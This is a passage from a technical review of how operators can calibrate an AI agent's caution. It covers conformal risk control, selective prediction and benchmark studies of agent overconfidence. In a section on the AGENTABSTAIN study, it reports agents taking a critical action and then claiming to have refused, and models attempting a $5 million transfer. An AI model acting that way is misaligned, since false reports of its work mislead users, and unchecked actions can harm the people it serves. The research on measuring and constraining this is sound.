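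The 40% failure rate among attempted tasks is what matters to anyone who relies on the agent's work. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital whose contract requires that an automatic check flag no more than 5% of the answers its medical assistant releases. Withheld answers don't count. The hospital can't wait for a long-run average, because a cluster of early errors would break the contract.

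Their method requires evidence that a confidence threshold is safe before the assistant can use it. It keeps a running score for each of several thresholds, calculated like the skeptic's score but with bets that the threshold is safe. The assistant uses the most permissive threshold whose score has passed a set level, and it releases nothing until one has. With high probability, the error rate among released answers stays close to the limit at all times, within a margin that shrinks as releases accumulate. The proof assumes that more confident answers fail less often and that the assistant doesn't change too abruptly. Khosravi and Huo compared ten methods, and only theirs both kept its guarantee and continued to release answers in every test. The time a threshold takes to pass grows with the inverse square of the gap between its error rate and the limit. If the limit is 5%, a threshold with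 a 3% error rate takes about four times as long to pass as one with a 1% error rate.

### Disasters, credit and fallbacks

A rule that learns from losses is a poor defense against events that should never happen even once. In conformal decision theory, the loss can't exceed 1. If a typo and a deleted database both count as 1, the rule responds to them identically. The operators could count the typo as 0.001 instead, but a target of 0.05 would still allow a deleted database every 20 tasks. If they lowered the target to one in a million, the extra term in the bound, 11/t, would take 11 million tasks to shrink to the size of the target. Starting the agent at full caution removes that term, but the agent would need about a million flawless tasks before it could become less cautious.

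Another problem is that a long run of good results can delay the agent's response to later failures. The telescoping sum shows that λ is a running total of losses above the target, in which old successes count as much as new ones. If the agent starts at 0 and completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, λ falls to −5. If it then failed every task, λ would take 64 failures to reach the safe setting of 1. The average loss across all 1,064 tasks would still be 6%, within the bound.

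Control engineers call this kind of accumulation windup, and operators can easily limit it by setting a floor on λ. With a floor of 0, the agent can fail at most 11 times in a row before it reaches the safe setting. The guarantee still holds, because the floor can only make λ higher than the original rule would, and it has no effect near λ_safe, where the proof relies on the losses to bring λ down.

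The theorem also depends on having something safe to fall back on. A forecaster setting a range always has this, since a range that includes everything never misses, but an agent may have no equivalent. If the people who receive its escalated tasks make errors on 10% of them and the target is 5%, no setting is safe enough, and λ rises forever without bringing the losses down to the target. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a robot that switches from its normal controller to a safer one when its predicted safety margin, corrected for past errors, becomes too small. The method doesn't certify that the safer controller is safe.

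### Reacting to losses or to forecasts

An agent that follows this rule compares its losses with a target that someone else has set, not with its own predictions as a trust-region program does. It can therefore become less cautious when its results fall short of its predictions, or more cautious when they match exactly.

The loss can also be based on prediction errors instead of bad outcomes, as in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024). The robot predicts where people will walk and uses that prediction to set a safety requirement for its own movements. After seeing where they actually walked, it calculates how far the requirement differed from the correct one. If the requirement was too lax, the robot becomes more cautious even if nobody was in danger, so it can learn from near misses and from errors that happened to be harmless.

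An operator can also make λ follow the shortfall itself. One way is to subtract λ from each forecast and then set

λ_next = λ + η(corrected forecast − result),

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The telescoping argument works here too. If λ reaches 1, the corrected forecast can't be above 0, so λ stops rising, and a similar limit stops it from falling too far. The average gap between corrected forecasts and results therefore shrinks toward zero on any sequence of tasks. For an agent that forecasts 0.80 and succeeds on 60%, λ hovers around 0.20. This needs no risk target, and the action threshold can still come from the costs. But it requires a result for every forecast, including those on tasks the agent escalates. It also corrects only the average, so it would do little for an agent like GPT-5-mini.

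### The step size

The bound for conformal decision theory is tighter with larger steps. In the example, the extra term is 101/t with a step size of 0.01, 11/t with 0.1 and 2/t with 1. At every step size, 19 successes cancel one failure, because that number depends only on the target, but larger steps move the agent further after each result. At 0.01, it takes 106 failures in a row to move λ from 0 to the safe setting of 1. At 1, a single failure moves it 95% of the way, and the agent swings between attempting nearly everything and nearly nothing. The bound doesn't reflect these swings because it measures only losses, and Lekeufack and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much useful work the agent does.

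The right step size depends on how fast conditions change. Gibbs and Candès derive an upper bound on their method's error, and this bound is lowest when the step size is proportional to the square root of the rate at which the correct setting moves. If conditions change four times as fast, the steps should be about twice as large. If conditions never change, any fixed step is eventually too large and only adds variation, as moving Deming's funnel after each marble did.

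Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, even if the data are perfectly stable, a forecaster with a fixed step size will infinitely often give prediction ranges that contain almost nothing and ranges that contain almost everything. The long-run coverage is correct only because these errors balance.

One solution is to make the steps smaller over time. If the step size is proportional to t^(−0.6), for example, the hundredth step is 6% as large as the first and the ten-thousandth is 0.4% as large. On stable data, the width settles at the correct value, so coverage is eventually right for each forecast and not just on average. The guarantee for arbitrary data still holds, but the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/T^0.4 instead of 1/T.

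Small steps make the forecaster slow to adapt when conditions suddenly change. In the paper, the forecaster can return to large steps whenever a change seems likely, and the long-run guarantee holds as long as these resets are rare and the steps don't shrink too fast between them. An operator could use an alarm like the skeptic's running score to decide when to reset. The agent would then respond strongly to results that are unlikely to be bad luck, and only slightly to the rest.

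Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, borrow from the controllers that engineers use to hold a quantity such as temperature steady. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three parts of such a controller:

- The proportional part widens the range after a miss and narrows it after a hit. It changes the width directly, in steps of about a tenth of the largest recent error. Adaptive conformal inference changes a percentile instead, which can make the range infinite after a run of misses, as happened to the robot that froze.
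- The integral part responds to the running total of excess misses. The correction can be mild while the total is small and become extremely strong if it grows too large.
- The derivative part is a second model that predicts how large the next error will be, so the range can widen before a miss.

One test of the PID method used four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California. The forecasts came from the combined model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications, and their ranges were supposed to contain the actual number 80% of the time. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the original ranges contained it only twice, because the model kept predicting too few deaths. The PID method's ranges contained it seven times.

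Most of that improvement came from the second model. The wave reached most states at about the same time, but the official forecasts largely ignored connections between states. The second model used data from all 50 states, so it could learn from errors in other states and correct California's forecasts. A rule that used only California's results would have reacted at least four weeks late.

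## How can a threshold be set from past results before the agent acts?

Rules that adjust an agent's caution after each result depend on its failures. If the operators have a record of similar tasks, they can use it to set the action threshold before the agent starts work.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means abstaining when confidence is below a threshold. Chow's rule sets that threshold by comparing the harm of an error with the harm of abstaining, and it assumes the system's probabilities are the true ones. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were very inaccurate.

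In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe a method that needs neither accurate probabilities nor numerical penalties. They doubt that anyone could sensibly assign a penalty to an autopilot handing control back to the driver, so the user sets an acceptable error rate instead. The method is designed to maximize coverage, the share of cases the system answers, while keeping selective risk, the error rate on those cases, within that limit.

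They sorted about 5,000 labeled images by a neural network's confidence and searched for a threshold at which an upper bound on the selective risk stayed just below the limit. The bound holds with 99.9% probability. The network was right on 93.5% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, when it answered every case. With a threshold, it did as follows on new images:

| Error limit | Images answered | Errors among answers |
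|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The method uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it still works when every score is too high. The share of cases the agent can answer depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, a network that answered 60% of cases got 10% of those answers wrong with one confidence score and more than 20% wrong with another.

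### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Suppose the operators have n past tasks and know, for each one, the agent's forecast and whether its attempt succeeded. For any threshold λ, a past task has a loss of 1 if the agent would have attempted it and failed. The loss is 0 if the agent would have succeeded or escalated. The operators choose the least cautious λ for which

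average loss on past tasks ≤ ε − (1 − ε)/n,

where ε is the risk target. The expected loss on the next task is then at most ε.

The margin (1 − ε)/n comes from considering what the operators would do if they could include the next task in their record. They would choose the least cautious threshold with an average loss of at most ε over all n + 1 tasks. If the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next task is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be at most ε.

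The operators don't know the next result, so they assume the worst and count it as a failure. Their condition becomes

(past failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

which rearranges to the rule above. Any threshold that passes this stricter test is at least as cautious as the imagined one. Since raising the threshold can never turn a loss of 0 into a loss of 1, the expected loss is still at most ε.

With ε = 0.1, the condition allows at most 0.1 × (n + 1) − 1 failures, which is 9 in 100 tasks or 1 in 20. With 8 tasks the formula gives −0.1, so even a record with no failures doesn't meet the condition. The rule then uses the safest setting, and the agent escalates everything. Meeting the condition requires at least 9 past tasks for a target of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

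An agent with a short record can therefore be very cautious even if it has never fallen short of its predictions. This caution fades as the record grows, because the one imagined failure matters less.

Here is how the rule works on a record of 100 tasks with the same target of 10%:

| Forecast | Tasks | Failures | Failures if the agent attempts these and all higher forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
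| 0.80 | 30 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 19 |

The agent may attempt tasks forecast at 0.80 or more, which in the past results meant 80 attempts and exactly 9 failures. The rule would have selected the same tasks if the agent had forecast 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three groups. The error rate among attempted tasks is 11%, and the rule meets its 10% target only because the 20 escalated tasks count as losses of zero.

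### An average guarantee and a confident one

The guarantee is an average over all the records the operators might have collected, in which lucky and unlucky records balance out, but the operators have only one record. Suppose an agent would fail often if it attempted everything, and no two of its forecasts are the same. With 100 past tasks and a 10% target, the chosen threshold has a 45% chance of a true failure rate above 10%, and a 6% chance of one above 15%.

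In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp tissue that a program could miss in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average was within the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee. The operators also choose a small probability δ, and the true risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To test a threshold, they assume it is unsafe and accept it only if such good past results would then be unlikely. One way to avoid accepting unsafe thresholds is to test the most cautious threshold first, move to less cautious ones, and stop at the first that fails.

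The extra confidence requires a better record. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, an exact binomial test gives these limits:

| Past tasks | Failures allowed by conformal risk control | Failures allowed by *Learn then Test* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No threshold qualifies | No threshold qualifies |
| 20 | 1 | No threshold qualifies |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |

*Learn then Test* can also control the error rate among attempted tasks. Conformal risk control can't do this directly, because that rate may rise as the agent becomes more cautious. If an agent fails on one of ten attempts, and a higher threshold then makes it skip five of the tasks it would have completed, its error rate doubles to one in five. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can miss its target by almost any amount when losses can rise with the threshold.

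### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses a conformal threshold to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above the threshold. If only one remains, it acts, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

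The researchers set the cutoff from 400 labeled examples so that the correct option would pass it often enough. Labeling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. In longer tasks, a robot's actions affect what it sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. The researchers therefore treated each whole task as one example and scored it by the lowest probability the model had assigned to any correct step.

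In 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. The arm chose correct plans in 76% of trials and asked for help on 58% of steps. A simpler method, which kept the most probable options until their combined probability passed a limit, asked on 72% of steps when tuned to choose correct plans equally often. Without help, the arm chose correct plans in 41% of trials.

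The cutoff also compensated for a worse model. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, Google's PaLM-2L asked for help in 67% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to ask in 86% because it favored some answer letters regardless of their content, but it still reached the target.

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot sees the objects correctly and that the person answers truthfully. The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%.

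### Language models that decline to answer

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied conformal risk control to Google's Gemini Pro. The model answered a question once, then ten more times with more randomness, and estimated how many of the ten answers agreed with the original. It gave the original answer only if the agreement reached a threshold. On a set of questions about people's schedules, with a target of 5% wrong answers, it declined this often:

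| Calibration questions | Errors the rule allows | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 15 | No threshold qualifies | 100% |
| 20 | 0 | 36% |
| 30 | 0 | 61% |
| 40 | 1 | 42% |
| 100 | 4 | 38% |
| 3,200 | 159 | 33% |

The increase from 36% to 61% looks odd but fits the formula. The rule allows no errors at all until it has 39 questions, and a record of 30 is more likely than a record of 20 to contain a confident mistake. (Each figure is an average over only ten random samples, so chance also plays a part.)

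With 3,200 calibration questions, the model gave wrong answers to 3.5% of all questions. It answered only two thirds of them, so about 5.2% of its answers were wrong. With a different confidence score, based on the probability the model assigned to its own text, it declined 61% of questions instead of 33%. The statistical formula also mattered. With one formula for 95% confidence, which makes poor use of right-or-wrong data, the model declined every question even with 900 examples.

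More evidence can also make a system permanently cautious. In a test on trivia questions with a target of 10%, a model used a simple score that counted matching answers in whole numbers. With 300 or more calibration questions, it declined everything, presumably because too many of its wrong answers had full agreement. With a finer version of the score, the model answered about 35% of the questions.

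The researchers also needed a threshold for deciding when two differently worded answers meant the same thing, and they set it in a separate conformal step. A follow-up, *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024), showed how to set both thresholds together from one set of examples.

### Conformal Policy Control

A record of past tasks is less useful when the operators want to deploy an agent that behaves differently from the one that produced the record. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to set how far a new policy may depart from it. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The operators must already have a policy that meets the risk target, and they must be able to calculate how likely each policy is to take a given action.

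For each action, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the safe one. This is the likelihood ratio. They then cap the ratio at a number β, so the probability of an action becomes proportional to

min(new probability, β × safe probability).

A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the new one. (Unlike λ, a higher β means less caution.)

Suppose a coding agent can escalate a bug, patch the code or rewrite it:

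| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Likelihood ratio | Capped at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | 20% |
| Patch | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 60% |
| Rewrite | 5% | 60% | 12 | 20% |

With β = 2, the cap lowers the probability of a rewrite from 60% to 2 × 5% = 10%. The three probabilities then add up to 50%, so each one doubles to bring the total back to 100%.

If patches fail 4% of the time, rewrites fail 30% and escalations never fail, the failure rate is 2.5% under the safe policy, 19.2% under the new one and 8.4% under the capped one. The operators can estimate the capped policy's rate from the safe policy's past results, without running the capped policy. The capped policy chooses rewrites four times as often as the safe policy, so they count each past rewrite four times and weight each other action by its own ratio.

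Like ordinary conformal risk control, the method also adds an imaginary failure, and gives it the largest weight any action could have, which is 4 here. With 1,000 typical past tasks, the estimate becomes (84 + 4)/1,004, or 8.8%, which meets a target of 10%. With 100 tasks it is (8.4 + 4)/104, or 11.9%, so the agent would have to stay closer to the safe policy, again only because its record is short.

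### When more caution can mean more risk

Ordinary conformal risk control assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. This assumption fails for policies because β changes how often the agent takes each action, and moving toward the safe policy may replace one action with a riskier one. Suppose patches fail 30% of the time and rewrites 4%. The failure rate is then 11.4% under the new policy, 20% at β = 1.2 and 7.7% under the safe policy.

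If operators chose the boldest policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable, they would also tend to pick policies whose risk they had underestimated, as in the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues instead start near the safe policy, raise β step by step, and stop before the first value that fails the test. With a target of 12%, this search would never reach the new policy in the example, even though that policy's failure rate of 11.4% is acceptable.

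The method still needs a substitute for the missing assumption. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. If caution never increases the loss, the chosen setting is stable, and if the setting is stable, the risk is under control. A method that is stable for some other reason can therefore skip the first step. Prinster and colleagues measure stability by s, the average relative change in β when one past case replaces another. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and ε is at most 0.5, the expected loss is at most

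ε + (1 − ε) × s.

If swapping one case typically changes β by 1%, a target of 10% becomes a guarantee of 10.9%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which would take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

### Three experiments

Prinster and colleagues first tested their search from safe to bold settings on an ordinary threshold. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and another model had split the answers into separate claims. The system removed claims below a confidence threshold, and its loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase that share, because it may remove true claims and leave a false one.

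Over 25 random splits, the search kept the average share of false claims at or below every target. It kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test*, and often many more. It had a similar advantage over a version of conformal risk control that replaces each answer's loss with the worst loss at any stricter threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) partly explains this advantage. Replacing the average loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold gives a lower estimate of risk than replacing each answer's loss separately.

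The other two experiments used the cap on likelihood ratios. In one, a program chose which data to collect to improve its predictions about a robot arm, the noise from aircraft wings, or people's use of healthcare. The researchers deliberately put off limits some of the data that an uncertain program would be most likely to choose. With a target of 20%, the method controlled the rate of forbidden choices while the predictions improved. In some cases, the predictions became more accurate than those of a program with no limit.

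In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates the design of proteins and other biological molecules. Many sequences were infeasible, like a protein that no cell could produce. After each round, the researchers scored the proposals and trained the model to make better ones. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With risk targets above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations.

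A target above 60% is very lenient, and an infeasible sequence used up only one evaluation. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much caution suits an agent whose failures do lasting damage. But it shows that the benefits of some caution can outweigh its drawbacks when failures use up a limited number of evaluations.

### If results fall short later

A threshold chosen from past results already allows for the overconfidence those results showed, so raising it again for the same shortfall would count the evidence twice. Operators should instead compare the new failure rate with the risk target, using the same measure as before.

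A failure rate clearly above the target could be due to bad luck in the past tasks used to set the threshold. However, with conformal risk control, 100 past tasks and a 10% target, such bad luck would push the true failure rate above 20% only about 0.2% of the time. If a test also rules out bad luck in the new results, the most likely explanation is that the new tasks no longer resemble the old ones. Users may be asking for different things, or an update may have changed the agent.

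The operators then need to recalibrate on recent tasks. Raising the threshold by a guessed amount might reduce the failures, but it would not restore the guarantee, and the agent's forecasts may no longer rank the new tasks correctly. Prinster and colleagues also say that operators may need to recalibrate when the situations an agent faces change, unless they accept some excess risk.

With a target of 10%, an agent starting a new record would escalate every task until it had results from at least nine new ones, but it can't get those results by escalating. The operators could have it attempt the new tasks in a test copy while people do the real work, then calculate the new threshold from those attempts.

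## What do language-model agents do when they fail?

A language-model agent might become more cautious even without an outside control such as a conformal threshold, because its context, the text it reads before each reply, can include a record of its failures. Researchers have looked for this response after failed tasks, partway through long tasks, and after someone disagreed with the model.

### Nine contracts

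Barkan and colleagues ran their nine-contract game 512 times with each model, once for every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks. All the tested models had completed the solvable tasks beforehand and failed the unsolvable ones. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and played with a slightly different set of tasks.) With gains and losses of $1, a model would break even on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract. A model that could perfectly distinguish solvable from unsolvable tasks would earn $0.50 per contract.

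The researchers warned the models in the prompt that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be "more judicious in the future", so any caution the models then showed came partly from following the prompt.

Despite the warning, every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat but accepted far fewer contracts. From about the fifth contract on, it accepted half, the right share, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet.

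A simple calculation shows how much the models should have lowered their forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts 0.80 on every contract and fails four of the first eight. Someone who initially considered success rates of 0.80 and 0.50 equally likely should now give 0.50 a probability of 86% and forecast 0.54 for the ninth contract. Even eight results justify a larger correction than most of the models made.

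### Caution without better judgment

The models that earned more hardly improved at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't rise at all. To see how it could still profit, note that the average profit per contract is

share accepted × (2 × success rate among accepted contracts − 1).

A model that accepts every contract succeeds on half of them and earns nothing, however well its forecasts rank the tasks. If the same model accepts only the half with the highest forecasts and succeeds on 65% of those, it earns 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.15 per contract offered. Caution let the Sonnet models use their existing ability to tell which tasks were more likely to succeed. A model without that ability would gain nothing from caution, because half of its accepted contracts would fail no matter how many it accepted.

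Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. For each level of earnings so far, they looked for the forecast that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. This threshold correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions. At the threshold p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

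where u(w) is the value the model places on having earned w dollars. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. An agent that cared only about average profit would use 0.5. All the models were risk-averse, meaning that they gave losses more weight than equal gains.

Risk aversion helps explain why a modest drop in forecasts could cause a large drop in acceptances. If many forecasts lie just above the 0.75 threshold, lowering them all by 5 percentage points pushes a large share below it. Risk aversion also means that the models' forecasts and thresholds were both too high for this game, and these two errors partly cancelled.

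The game's one large limitation is that Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could solve the whole task before stating its forecast. Models that reason about their past failures might learn more from them.

Models show a similar underreaction when tasks become harder. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a terminal. On the easier of two benchmarks, forecasts exceeded success rates by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, all the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates dropped further, so each gap grew by 2 or 3 points.

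### Forecasts partway through a task

An agent that recognizes a failing attempt early can stop before it wastes more time or does damage. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models can do this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each model could run up to 70 commands and had to forecast its success after each one. The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each bug.

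For most of the ten model configurations, the forecasts didn't improve. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although it was the weakest model at the tasks. The Sonnet models' forecasts rose quickly on tasks they later completed and slowly on tasks they later failed. Their forecasts therefore separated successes from failures better at first, but worse than at the start once the forecasts for failing tasks had also risen. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others. But several Sonnet models separated successes from failures much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work.

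Kaddour and colleagues found average forecasts moving in the opposite direction. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. At several stages, a second agent estimated the chance of success:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
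| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Review of the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The last forecasts jump back up partly because the final reviewer saw the patch and the modified code, while the agent that made the midway forecasts read a record of the work so far.

The midway decline in forecasts contained almost no information about which attempts would fail, although it resembles healthy caution. Average forecasts for successful and failing attempts stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Opus 4.5's forecast fell further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38). An operator who escalated whenever Opus's forecast dropped sharply would have interrupted a slightly larger share of the successful attempts than of the failing ones. If the operator instead escalated whenever a forecast was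 below 0.75, the decision would depend more on when they asked for the forecast than on the task. Gemini's average forecast was above that threshold halfway through and below it by the three-quarter mark.

A predictable rise or fall in an agent's estimate of its chance of success is a sign of error. Shaikh proves that a correct running estimate equals, at every step, its expected value at the next step. New evidence can move the estimate either way, but anyone who expects it to fall should lower it now. Sonnet's rising forecasts and Opus's falling ones both break this rule. An operator could remove the average drift by recalibrating the forecasts separately at each stage, but that would not show which attempts were failing.

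A single AUROC can mix up two skills, telling easy tasks from hard ones and telling successful attempts at a task from failed ones, so Hathidara measures them separately. Two small, untrained Qwen2.5 models did household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. Their stated confidence during the first few steps distinguished easy tasks from hard ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Among attempts at the same task, however, confidence at the first step predicted success no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.40. Over all steps, confidence reached 0.65 for both models, but the number of steps taken so far did better, at 0.75 and 0.68. For agents like these, a step limit would detect failing attempts better than asking how confident they are.

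*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that an agent's uncertainty early in a long research task did not predict whether it would fail. The study tested five models on three benchmarks and measured uncertainty by the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they assigned to their own words, and the consistency of their output. Agents often drop one line of search and start another, so early doubts may concern an approach the agent later abandons.

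Useful warning signs can still appear during an attempt. In Shaikh's experiment, a small coding model handed some tasks to a larger one. Shaikh trained an estimator on past attempts with known outcomes instead of asking the small model for a forecast. The estimator got better at separating successes from failures as the small model wrote more. At equal cost, handing over during an attempt worked better than waiting for a complete answer. The models were small members of the Qwen2.5-Coder family, so the result may not hold for stronger agents on long tasks.

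### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried to make the final reviews less optimistic by telling the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the patch was correct. For one patch that failed, a one-line fix, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success because the fix matched the surrounding code. A reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

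This adversarial review lowered the average forecast from 73% to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 77% to 62% for Gemini and from 61% to 47% for Opus. All three averages were still at least 20 points too high. Each adversarial review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

Lowering forecasts helps in choosing between tasks only if they drop more for bad patches than for good ones. Adversarial review lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, almost the same as subtracting a constant. The average gap between forecasts and success rates was 0.30 after adversarial review and 0.01 after Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that fits a curve from the original forecasts to the actual results. Recalibration therefore worked better for this model, although it doesn't help tell good patches from bad ones.

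Adversarial review may have provided real information about the other two models. Gemini's forecasts dropped by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Opus's dropped by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The sample is large enough to show that the agents are overconfident but too small to rank methods by discrimination. An observed success rate over 100 tasks typically differs from the true rate by about 5 points, much less than the gaps in the table. The AUROCs are far less certain because Gemini, for example, completed only 22 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts made before starting and from 0.46 to 0.70 for ordinary reviews. Forecasts made before starting discriminated slightly better than ordinary reviews for all three models, but chance could explain each difference.

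Using several models didn't solve the problem, because agreement between them was poor evidence of success. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With adversarial review, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Recognizing when to stop

Agents can also decline to proceed because they notice something wrong with the task, without stating a probability. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other differed only by a single change that made it wrong to proceed. For example, an agent might be asked to summarize the approved 2024 draft of a law when the official registry lists a 2025 version as approved.

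To pass a pair, the agent had to act in the first case and, in the second, refuse or ask for clarification without taking the critical action. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses, and acting at random can't score above 25% on average. The table gives the percentage of pairs passed, with the average covering all 17 models tested:

| What should stop the agent | Average | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
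|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | 28 | 40 | 37 | 30 |
| Conflicting instructions | 33 | 69 | 64 | 41 |
| High stakes | 36 | 48 | 53 | 43 |
| Ambiguous request | 39 | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Missing detail | 51 | 55 | 69 | 61 |
| A risk that emerges during the work | 55 | 67 | 74 | 61 |
| A tool that fails | 56 | 66 | 49 | 76 |
| No suitable tool | 67 | 80 | 97 | 75 |
| All categories | 46 | 59 | 60 | 53 |

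Agents did best when they lacked the means to continue and worst when they had the means but the evidence or instructions conflicted. Of these cases, a failed tool is the most similar to an agent's own failure. Among pairs in which the agent handled the normal version correctly, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always stopped when the tool failed, Opus 4.7 stopped 96% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped only 31% of the time.

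Being good at carrying out tasks did not make the models good at stopping when they should. On average, they passed 81% of the tasks they should carry out and 59% of those they should refuse. A model that handled the normal version of a task correctly was, if anything, slightly less likely to handle the altered version correctly. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

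Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 have nearly the same overall score but would suit different work. Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out and 65.4% of those it should refuse, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Suppose that failing to do a legitimate task loses 1 point and failing to refuse a bad one loses 4. Opus then loses fewer points if more than about one request in five is bad, and Gemini does if bad requests are rarer. (This treats every failed refusal as equally harmful, which exaggerates the harm from agents that simply stopped without explaining why.)

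Such silent stops made up 18% of all attempts at tasks the agents should have refused. In another 20%, the agent neither held back nor raised the problem. In 2.6%, it took the critical action and then claimed to have refused, which could lead a user to believe no harm had occurred. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten tasks that involved changing something. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

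In the categories where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of these agents' failures occurred after a tool had returned the warning sign. The models were also no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only required a report. Liu and colleagues found that they correctly refused 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

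Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether operators can control an agent's caution by stating the action threshold in its instructions. The test used factual questions and a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Stating a threshold of 0.75 led them to abstain on 20% of questions. Adding the instruction "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Changing the threshold itself had almost no effect:

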